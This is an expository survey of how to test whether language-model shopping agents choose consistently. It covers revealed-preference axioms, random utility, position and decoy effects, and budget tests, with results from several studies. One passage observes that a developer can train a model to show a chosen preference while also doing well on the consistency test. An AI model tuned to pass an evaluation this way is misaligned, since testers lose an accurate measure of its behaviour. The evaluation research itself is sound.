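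Browsing logs are useful even without provisional choices. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for a satisficer whose every step is recorded. It should buy the last item it looked at, unless it has looked at everything, and it should be less likely to keep looking when the best item it has found so far is better. An agent that inspects five of ten drives and then buys the second one it saw fails the first prediction.

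But an agent can open a page without considering what is on it. About half the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom. If such a student selected the tenth option, they had presumably passed the first nine, so the tenth should be worth more than any of them. This held in about 92% of cases with short sums but only about 58% with long ones, which Caplin and colleagues take to suggest that the students hadn't fully examined everything they passed. A student may also work out a sum, reject it and never click on it, so clicks can miss options that the student considered.

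An agent's log records which text entered its context. If a drive never appeared there, the agent almost certainly didn't consider it in that session, but a drive that did appear may still have had no influence on the choice. The tester can check by making the drive much better, for instance by cutting its price to a dollar, and repeating the session. If the agent switches to it, the agent was reading that part of the page. If not, it may have overlooked the drive or distrusted the price. Testers need to distinguish limited search from poor judgment because the two need different remedies. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people under time pressure chose well among the items they had seen.

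### Separating noise from inconsistency

An agent with a stable ranking may still sometimes choose against it. Suppose it takes its favourite in 90% of sessions and otherwise picks another drive at random. If the tester runs each of the 11 menus once, all the choices fit a single ranking only about 35% of the time. Repeating each menu 30 times and using the most common choice almost eliminates this problem.

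The tester also needs to know how often the agent chooses each option, because looking only at the most common choice can miss a violation. If the agent takes a from {a, b} in 60% of sessions and from {a, b, c} in 80%, a is the most common choice both times, so alpha holds, but regularity fails because adding c raises a's share.

Detecting small differences in shares takes many sessions. With 30 repeats, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To detect a rise from 45% to 55% reliably, the tester would need roughly 390 sessions on each menu. Pooling all 12 combinations of layout and limit gives 360 per menu, but it mixes any effects of layout and limit into the result. A design with 132 combinations allows so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance.

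To see how much of the variation is noise, we can compare the best-fitting ranking with the best-fitting rule of any kind. Suppose the agent makes these choices in 30 sessions per menu:

| Menu | Most common choice | Sessions that match it | Sessions that match the ranking a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | 27 | 27 |
| {b, c} | b | 27 | 27 |
| {a, c} | c | 18 | 12 |
| {a, b, c} | a | 24 | 24 |

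No rule that picks one drive from each menu can match more than 96 of the 120 sessions, because the agent itself varies in the other 24. The best ranking matches 90. Inconsistency thus accounts for at most six sessions, and noise for four times as many. Even the six are doubtful, since a fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 more than a third of the time. (The rule of any kind has an advantage here, because it can fit accidents in the data. Choosing both rules on half of the sessions and scoring them on the other half removes it.)

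Chang and colleagues calculate how far the observed choice shares are from the nearest shares that a random utility model could produce. If option a's share rises from 45% to 55% when option c is added to the menu, the nearest shares consistent with such a model are both close to 50%. Resampling the data then shows whether the distance is larger than noise would explain.

### Measuring the size of a departure

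A pass-or-fail test treats an agent with one inconsistent choice the same as an agent with no ranking at all. Houtman and Maks introduced the simplest remedy in 1985, which is to find the largest set of choices that fits one ranking and count the choices left over. The step-limited agent took B from {A, B, C} and {A, B}, and C from {A, C} and {B, C}. Its score is one, because dropping one choice makes the rest fit a ranking. The score doesn't show which choice was the mistake, since dropping the choice from {A, B, C} leaves the ranking C, B, A, and dropping the choice from {B, C} leaves B, C, A.

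This count also ignores how bad each choice was. Suppose two agents follow the ranking a, b, c, d on every menu except the full one, where one takes b and the other takes d. Both have a score of one. Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015 to count swaps instead. The number of swaps for a choice is the number of available options that rank above the chosen one, and the ranking used is the one that makes the total across all choices smallest. The agent that takes b needs one swap, and the agent that takes d needs three.

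Agents that divide a budget among several goods call for a measure that uses prices. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, from 1973, asks how much of each budget we would have to disregard before the contradictions disappear. Suppose an agent has $100 a day for office supplies:

- On Monday, notebooks cost $10 and pens $5. It buys 8 notebooks and 4 pens.
- On Tuesday, notebooks cost $5 and pens $10. It buys 4 notebooks and 8 pens.

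On each day, the other day's basket would have cost $80, so each basket appears better than the other. If we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, neither basket counts as rejected and the contradiction disappears. The index is 0.8, and an agent without contradictions scores 1.

Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 despite a contradiction if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. He proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability one, as long as the agent spends its whole budget. A test could instead measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent by exploiting its contradictions. Such measures are positive exactly when there is a contradiction, but a small change in a purchase can make them jump. None of these price-based measures applies to the four-drive design, where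 the agent picks one drive.

### Whether a random agent would pass

A pass is weak evidence of a stable preference if an agent choosing at random would often pass too. If the test includes every menu, a random agent satisfies alpha a quarter of the time with three options, but only 24 times in 20,736 with four. If the test includes only the six pairs that four options form, 24 of the 64 possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so a random agent passes 37.5% of the time.

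Allowing mistakes raises the pass rate. With three options, dropping one choice can always make the rest fit a ranking, so every agent passes a test that allows one mistake. With four options and all 11 menus, 384 patterns are at most one choice away from a ranking, and an agent choosing at random passes about 2% of the time.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) provides a human benchmark for this design. Members of an online knitting community chose among four knitted dresses, once from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more dresses. Of the 277 people, 195 made choices that fitted a ranking of the dresses perfectly, and another 56 would have done so if one choice had been different.

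More flexible models need a stricter comparison because they can also fit random choices. A limited-attention model, using an attention filter, fit the choices of 91.5% of the 82 people whose choices didn't fit a ranking, but also those of 37% of simulated random choosers. A shortlisting model, in which people eliminate options by one criterion and choose among the rest by another, fit only 5% of the 82 and, in its strictest form, fewer than 1% of random choosers. The limited-attention model does better if we compare the models by the difference between the two rates, but the shortlisting model does better if we use their ratio.

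Leaving out menus can make a test useless. In a second experiment with five ponchos, participants saw every menu except those with three options. A model of limited attention could then explain the choices of all 167 people who didn't fit a ranking, but also those of all 10,000 simulated random choosers. A tester who drops menus to save money should first simulate random choices on the remaining ones. For tests that include every menu that can be made from four options, Petralia estimates in a doctoral thesis what share of all possible choice patterns several such models can explain.

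Other alternatives besides random choice are worth ruling out. An agent that always buys the first drive satisfies alpha as long as the order is fixed, and the tester can detect this only by reversing the list. Before testing the real agent, the tester can run a few simple scripts through the shop: one that maximises a known ranking, one that takes the first drive, one that satisfices and one with cyclic preferences. If the maximising script fails when it can see every drive, the shop has a bug. If any of the other scripts passes every test, the design is missing a needed comparison.

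### Software

With four options, a short script can check all 24 possible rankings against the agent's most common choices. Prest, a free desktop program by Gerasimou and Tejiščák, calculates how many choices must be dropped for the rest to fit ranking-based models, including some that allow incomplete preferences. PrefGraph covers models of limited attention.

Limited attention is much harder to check by brute force. Even with four options, there are about 630 million combinations of a ranking and a consideration set for each menu. Akgün and Gerasimou use constraint programming, a method in which the user describes the unknowns and the conditions they must meet, and a general solver finds every solution. The solver alternates between deduction and trial. For example, if an agent takes x from {x, y}, then y can't have eliminated x at the shortlisting stage, so the solver discards every explanation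 in which y eliminates x, without trying each one.

The models are written in a language called Essence, and two free tools, Conjure and Savile Row, translate them for a solver called Minion. Minion completed the calculations for both knitting experiments within a few hours on an ordinary laptop. A tester can change the model of how an agent chooses without writing a new search algorithm.

The method lists every explanation that fits, and there are often too many to be useful. For people whose choices of dresses could be explained by limited attention, it found an average of 1,932 explanations per person. Akgün and Gerasimou discard an explanation if another has the same ranking but lets the person consider more options, which leaves about eight. When the same people's deviations from a ranking were treated as mistakes, an average of 1.5 rankings per person came closest to their choices.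 A tester may therefore learn more about what an agent prefers from a ranking that fits with one or two mistakes than from a more flexible model that fits perfectly.

Chang and colleagues have published a solver, d-rum-testing-gpu, that tests random utility on choice shares rather than single choices. It accepts data with missing menus by treating the missing shares as additional unknowns. On a desktop with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, it handles up to 35 options when the data consist mainly of pairs, and up to 24 when they cover many larger menus. More options can make the test more sensitive. In a pilot study of choice overload with 25 options, the evidence against random utility was stronger in the full data than in most random subsets of about half the options.

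## Results when the model sees the whole menu

A prompt that lists every option removes the pages, the clicks and the step limit. If a model still chooses inconsistently, the cause must be how it reads or weighs the list. These tests therefore give a baseline for agents that have to browse.

### Random utility with 18 watches

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues reported a test in which two inexpensive but fairly advanced language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, chose from menus of Apple Watches. The prompt cast the model as a buyer spending its own money, not as an assistant. It ruled out ties, refusals and "none of them", and required the reply to be only a number. In the sample prompt, the model chose a 46-millimetre watch for $329 over a 42-millimetre watch from the same series for $299.

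Eighteen watches can form 262,125 menus of two or more. The researchers used all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and 3% of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. They showed each of these menus to each model 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time. This produced about 17.6 million answers per model.

No random utility model fits the answers of either system (p = 0.000 to three decimals for both). The distance to the nearest choice shares that fit such a model was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.94 to 14.84) and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.45 to 8.99). DeepSeek's distance is significantly smaller at the 10% level.

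Because the distances grow with the number of menus, they are easier to interpret when divided by the square root of 8,807, which gives a typical distance per menu. GPT-6 Luna's typical distance is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to another on every menu. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the equivalent shift is about 5 points. Both models clearly depart from random utility, but neither is close to choosing arbitrarily.

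A random utility model that fitted all 262,125 menus would also fit any sample of them, so if none fits the sample, none fits the full set. A fit on the sample would not have shown that a model fits the full set. The distance, however, depends on which menus were sampled. About 68% of the sampled menus contain between 7 and 11 watches, because most subsets of 18 items are of middling size. A test on pairs and triples alone might give quite different distances, and could even reverse the ranking of the two models.

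Shuffling the list also doesn't rule out position as the cause. Suppose a model scores watches *a*, *b* and *c* at 3, 2 and 1 points, and adds 1.5 points to whichever comes first in the list. When offered only *a* and *b*, it picks each half the time, because whichever comes first wins. When *c* is added, *b* still wins the third of orders in which it comes first, but *a* wins the rest, because *c* scores only 2.5 even when it comes first. The share of *a* rises from a half to two thirds, which violates regularity. A shuffled test would therefore reject this model, even though it has one fixed set of scores and a simple position bias.

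A tester could check whether order affects the model's answers by comparing its answers to the same menu in different orders. With 2,000 queries, each order of a pair comes up about 1,000 times and each order of a triple about 333 times. A menu of nine watches has 362,880 orders, so the tester would have to group them, for instance by which watch came first.

### Reading a preference from one token

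In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked a model to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, and answer with one letter. They described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster treated the score of each letter as the utility of that portfolio.

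They read the scores directly in seven models with downloadable weights. For five commercial models, they used repeated answers, or token probabilities where the provider supplied them. None of the twelve was a reasoning model, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are now well behind the most capable models.

If u(A) is the score of the letter A, the formula for its probability is

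P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, sets how random the output is. Economists know this as the conditional logit, a random utility model in which independent noise disturbs each option's utility.

Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives exp((u(A) − u(B))/τ), so the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are scored in the same prompt. The formula guarantees this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, for any set of scores, even meaningless ones, so it isn't an empirical finding. Transitivity within one prompt is also automatic, since numbers can't form a cycle.

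Testing independence requires changing the prompt. If the researchers add portfolio C, the model receives a new prompt and computes new scores, which may widen or shrink the gap between A and B. Independence requires that gap to stay the same, so there is no conflict with the watch experiment. Any single menu has a random utility representation, but a model could in principle use a different set of scores for each of 8,807 menus. Chang and colleagues tested whether one distribution of rankings fits them all.

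Buchanan and Foster computed six measures, each with a maximum of 1. Two of them produced almost no variation. Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk, and every model passed through indifference as one portfolio gradually improved. A third measure, the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters, was near 1 for most models, although Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. The remaining three were more revealing, as these seven models show:

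| Model | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ranks separate pairs without cycles | Keeps the same odds when a worse option joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
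| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A score near zero in the first column means the model almost always picks the same letter when A and B are the same portfolio. That costs the investor nothing, but the same bias can determine the choice between different portfolios that are about equally good. The researchers showed the open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This happened in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of pairs where one had the higher return and the other the lower risk, and in 42% of pairs with roughly equal utility.

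The last column should be read with care because its scores reflect proportional changes in odds. A twofold change gives 0.67 and a tenfold change gives 0.18. But if the odds fall tenfold from 1,000:1 to 100:1, the favourite's share only drops from 99.9% to 99.0%. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a change of about fifteenfold, which could alter many purchases or hardly any, depending on the starting odds. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't, and that this instability is visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between options.

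They also suggest that position bias and sensitivity to the added option are closely related, but their figures support this only weakly. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.24 across the twelve models, and Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite show opposite patterns.

### What wording and reasoning change

Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion from the same scores by fitting the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the degree of risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011.

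That range is wide enough to change which portfolio a model should choose. If one portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 30%, the formula ranks the safer one higher when β is above about 0.0069. Based on the estimates from the main prompt, Llama 3.1 8B (β = 0.0091) should take the safer portfolio and Qwen 3 8B (β = 0.0031) should take the riskier one.

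The researchers then presented the same portfolios in a compact table instead of full sentences. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, so the formula now predicts that the model will choose the riskier portfolio. The estimate for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried. Each model therefore has to be tested separately to determine whether its measured risk attitude comes from the model or the prompt.

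Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to single-token answers about portfolios. They say they measure a model's default preference before it reasons, and they leave open whether that preference survives longer deliberation. As a check, they let four of the open models explain their reasoning before choosing. Position bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds favoring the first position rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

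This is weak evidence about current reasoning models because all four models were small. Tak and colleagues (2026), cited by Andrews, found that violations of the axioms of expected utility were widespread in language models, but substantially fewer in models that used more reasoning tokens. A tester should measure how reasoning affects the agent rather than assume the direction of the effect.

In one part of the study, the researchers tested their method on a known preference by training Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045. The method recovered 0.00456 on portfolios outside the training set, which is good evidence that it can find a preference when there is one. The training also penalised the model directly for position effects and for reacting to dominated options, and the model's score for treating identical portfolios alike rose from 0.836 to 0.987. A developer can therefore train a model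 to have a chosen preference and also to do well on such a test.

### Decoys

In the experiments above, the added portfolio was worse than both of the others. Marketing researchers more often use a decoy that is worse than only one of the other options. Huber and colleagues introduced this design in 1982, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted it for language models. In the control condition, the model chooses between two comparable brands. In the treatment condition, the choice also includes a third brand that is worse in every respect than brand 2 but not than brand 1. A model shows the decoy effect, or attraction effect, if adding the decoy tends to switch its choice from brand 1 to brand 2, which violates regularity.

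*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) applied the design to job candidates, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the recruiters. Adding a decoy generally raised the chances of the candidate who was better than the decoy in every respect. A decoy who was worse than both other candidates had little influence, as in experiments with people. Evidence for an effect from "phantom" decoys, a variant of the same idea, was less consistent.

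The result depended on how bad the decoy was and in what way. In the first experiment, GPT-4 showed no decoy effect for mechanical engineers. The researchers then varied the decoy's qualifications more widely, because research on people had shown that a badly placed decoy can make the effect seem negligible or reversed. If a single decoy fails to shift a model's choice, that is therefore poor evidence that the model is immune to the effect.

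The hiring study's results can be compatible with Buchanan and Foster's, even though Buchanan and Foster also added options worse than both alternatives and found that they moved the odds a good deal. Large changes in odds need not produce large changes in choice shares. The hiring study used models that are several generations old, so neither its positive nor its null results should replace a test of a current agent.

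### Dividing a budget

In a budget test, the model divides money or points instead of choosing one item. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran such a test on GPT-4o and three open models. The model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into payoffs at different rates, and the rates change over 25 rounds. In another task, the model divides the points between itself and someone else.

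The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, applies to chains of comparisons between what a buyer chose and what else it could have afforded. If a chain ranks basket x at least as high as basket y, the buyer must never have chosen y when x cost strictly less. By Sydney Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them.

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave such tasks to GPT-3.5 in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, the average critical cost efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who divided their budgets at random violated GARP.

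In another check, the researchers assembled artificial buyers, each from 25 choices drawn at random from different participants. At least 95% of the buyers assembled from people's choices violated GARP, while those assembled from GPT runs did so only 8% to 26% of the time, depending on the area. The GPT runs therefore behaved much more like one another than the people did.

A model can be highly consistent in these tasks without weighing the options much. A model that always spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP at any prices, whatever the goods are. Andrews also points out that the original tests had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and he expects GARP to be more demanding in richer settings.

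Human data suggest that a test with three goods and 50 budgets can be much more demanding. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment of this kind, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the average efficiency index was 0.870. This average is not comparable with GPT-3.5's 0.997 because the tasks differ. Research by Nitsch and colleagues (2022), cited in *GARP-EFM*, shows that the index is highly sensitive to test design.

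Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that models satisfied GARP substantially less often when given personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the approach to moral questions by having models answer the same survey many times with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. The choices varied from one model to another. A high score from a neutral prompt about two accounts is thus weak evidence about an agent that has a persona and faces a different kind of decision.

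### Whether large models have coherent utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues make the boldest claim about consistency. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. According to Andrews, they found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that some of the resulting goals are unappealing, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

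Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among followers of a religion, members of an animal species or citizens of a country. The fitted utility model assigns each outcome one utility, and the probability of choosing one outcome over another rises with the difference between their utilities. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. Checks for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also indicated consistent preferences.

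The basic finding replicates, but all the menus were pairs, which can reveal a cycle but not a violation of alpha or regularity. A model could reach 94% here and still switch between the first two outcomes whenever a third is added, which is the case where the portfolio and watch experiments found problems.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities affect anything besides the answers to such questions. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. A panel of three language models compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promise.

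| What the prompts varied | Side to watch | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | Urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and it held for every model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice task shouldn't count as evidence that a model has an incentive to bring about what it prefers.

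The utilities may still be meaningful despite this result. A model may treat the sponsor's promise as part of the exercise, or its ranking may guide what it recommends without changing how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) that fits the second possibility. Models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

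### General principles and particular cases

The pairwise tests also don't show how well a preference holds up when the question changes. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who found that models' answers on cultural matters were inconsistent from one prompt to another. Gu, Wang and Han compare what a model says in general with what it chooses in a particular case, which economists call stated and revealed preferences.

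They wrote 23 general questions and ten paraphrases of each, and recorded how often a model endorsed a principle. They then posed concrete cases, each in a fresh session, and recorded how often the model's choice followed the same principle. On average, the two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini had similar average gaps, but the size of each model's gap varied by topic. On questions about reciprocity, the gap was 62 points for GPT-4.1 and 29 for Gemini. On moral dilemmas, it was 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 42 for Gemini. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's choices departed from its stated principle by the full 100 points.

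Some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and in the matching case the model plays Peter, who picks between two women. A model can believe that most people care about looks and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Another question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of its cases a car can save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A model can accept the one-for-five trade and still refuse to swerve. The study is better evidence that general statements predict particular choices poorly than that the choices lack a stable ranking. Testing the ranking would require cases that repeat the same options in different menus or different words.

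## Results when the agent has to browse, scroll or search

An agent in a shop decides which listings to open and which of the opened listings to buy, and the layout can influence either decision. If position affects only what the agent opens, the agent may still follow one fixed ranking of everything it has seen, as the step-limited agent did. The agent isn't extensional if position affects which of the opened listings it buys, because the same drives in another order lead to a different purchase.

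### Opening a listing and buying it

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separate the two decisions. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. They also varied the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

The agents searched more extensively than people. They opened lower-ranked listings less often, as people do, but rank affected them less. They were least likely to open listings in the middle, which was not true of the people in the field data. Wadi and Ma compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models tend to use material in the middle of a long text less than material at either end.

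People may behave similarly. Ert and Fleischer, in *Mere Position Effect in Booking Hotels Online*, found that travellers were more likely to choose hotels at the top and bottom of a list than those in the middle. However, they measured the final choice, while Wadi and Ma measured which listings the agent opened.

Wadi and Ma found that position affected agents' choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. Every model that penalized middle listings did so less at higher effort. The same model may therefore fail a test of extensionality at one effort setting and come much closer to passing at another, so testers should use the setting the agent will have in practice.

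An agent with a stable ranking can violate alpha if it skips the middle of a list. Suppose an agent opens only the first two and last two listings. The shop lists drives a, b, c, d and e in that order, and the agent ranks c first and a second. It never opens c, so it buys a. If b sells out, the agent opens all four remaining listings and buys c.

This habit satisfies both of the earlier assumptions about limited attention. Removing a skipped listing doesn't change either end of the list, and a listing the agent opens on a long list is still near an end when the list gets shorter. The switch from a to c therefore implies that the agent ranks a above b under the attention filter assumption, and c above a under the choice overload assumption. Both conclusions are correct.

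Position effects on the purchase itself are hard to measure because the number of listings an agent opens also affects how often it buys each one. Suppose a shop lists ten equally good drives, and an agent with no position bias picks at random among the ones it has opened. In half of its sessions it opens only the first two, and in the other half it opens all ten. It buys the first drive in 30% of the sessions in which it opens it, but the equivalent figure for the tenth drive is only 10%. This is because the agent opens the tenth drive only in the long sessions, when it is choosing among ten drives instead of two. To isolate a bias in the purchase, a tester has to compare sessions in which the agent opened the same listings in different orders.

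### Stopping on the first page

An agent can search more than people do and still miss the best product. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in shops with mechanisms that steer them away from the best product. In the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high setting failed in 50 sessions. Each time, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the stated requirements, while a better one was on a page it never opened.

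A review of 200 sessions found that agents in failed sessions often compared only a few visible products, while agents in successful sessions searched more broadly. Agents in both groups frequently stated that they had searched enough, so such a statement in a log is poor evidence that the agent did.

In another experiment, *CAVEAT* moved one inferior product to a sponsored place among the first results, while keeping the request, the catalogue and the product's attributes the same. Each condition had 60 sessions, with three repetitions of 20 tasks. The results suggested that the agent's choices depend on what it sees early.

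An agent that buys an acceptable product on page one may be satisficing, meaning it takes the first acceptable product it sees, or it may be choosing the best product on that page and then stopping. A tester can tell these apart by shuffling the products within the page, which changes only the satisficer's purchase. If the purchase changes only when products move between pages, the agent's ranking may be stable but its search too short. More reasoning about the products on the first page would help such an agent only if it led the agent to turn the page.

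### Position effects when every product is in view

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, remove the agent's decisions about how to browse. Their mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four, with all the relevant information on one page. The agent receives a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. It has nothing to scroll through or click open, so a step limit doesn't affect its choice.

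The researchers generated 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In each scenario, they shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a conditional logit to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Buchanan and Foster applied the same formula to single letters, but here a product's utility is the sum of contributions from its price, rating, position and other attributes.

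For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224 to its utility, which multiplies the odds that the agent buys it by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. If the agent buys a certain toothpaste in 10% of sessions when it is in the bottom row, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. In the top row, the odds rise to 0.378, so the agent would buy it in about 27% of sessions (0.378/1.378).

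This calculation leaves the other seven products where they were, but on a full grid another product has to move down. Suppose the toothpaste swaps places with a rival directly above it, and each had a 10% share before the swap. The toothpaste's share then rises to about 29%, and the rival's falls to about 2.5%. The toothpaste now outsells the rival by more than eleven to one, although only their positions have changed.

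The three models also favour different parts of the page. The shares below follow from the fitted coefficients if all eight products are identical, in which case an agent without position effects would take each position 12.5% of the time:

| Model | Effect of the top row on the odds | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | × 3.4 | Top row, column 2 (27%) | Bottom row, column 1 (3%) |
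| GPT-4.1 | × 2.8 | Top row, column 1 (37%) | Bottom row, column 3 (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | × 1.4 | Top row, column 3 (20%) | Bottom row, column 2 (6%) |

These effects are large compared with the effect of price. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise the price by 113% and keep the same share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

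All three models break extensionality here, since all the products were in view. A model may have missed part of a screenshot, which could explain some of the effect, but the prompt asked the agent to examine the entire screenshot and explain how each product performed on its criteria.

All three models also favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. But they sometimes missed small advantages, even when the products were otherwise identical. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one in 28.7% of trials. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer mistakes.

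### Product feeds, model updates and instructions

These effects also occur without a visual page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without images, giving the agents a ranked list of product data in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. An agent that shops through a retailer's data feed can therefore fail the same test as one that looks at the retailer's website.

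The effects can change when a developer updates a model. While the researchers were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official release. In an experiment that shuffled the positions of the same products, the coefficient for the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 0.93 with the preview and by 1.8 with the official release.

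The update also changed which products sold best. The most frequent choice of toilet paper switched from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. These shares are averages over shuffled positions, so the new position bias alone is unlikely to explain the switch. A ranking that is stable in one version of a model may not hold in the next.

A model may change even when its name does not. Allouah and colleagues ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew significantly. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again reported that position effects differ from model to model.

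Allouah and colleagues tried to reduce position bias by telling the agents to ignore where a product appeared and judge only its description, price, ratings, reviews and tags. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the position coefficients didn't change significantly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coefficient for the top row fell from 0.659 to 0.420, so being in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.5, down from 1.9. The model's bias against the first two columns also weakened, but its bias toward the third grew.

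A second instruction, to ignore position and prioritise price, made the agents much more sensitive to price. With the ordinary prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds by about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18% for GPT-4.1. With the new instruction, the same cut raised them by 81% and 165% respectively. Some position bias remained, so a user can change an agent's ranking with one sentence while its choices still depend on layout. This is a good reason to shuffle the layout in a test even if the prompt tells the agent to ignore position.

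### Two tabs and ten actions

In Cherep and colleagues' ABxLab, the agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and has to switch tabs and scroll to compare them. The software intercepts each page before the agent sees it and can change prices or add a line of text below the title. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 sessions, each limited to ten actions.

The main experiment used 50 pairs of products from the same category with similar prices and ratings. A second set of 50 pairs had identical ratings, and the researchers then equalised their prices as well. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the agent was to buy a product if it viewed that product first. A negative number means the agent favoured the product it viewed second.

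| Model | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |

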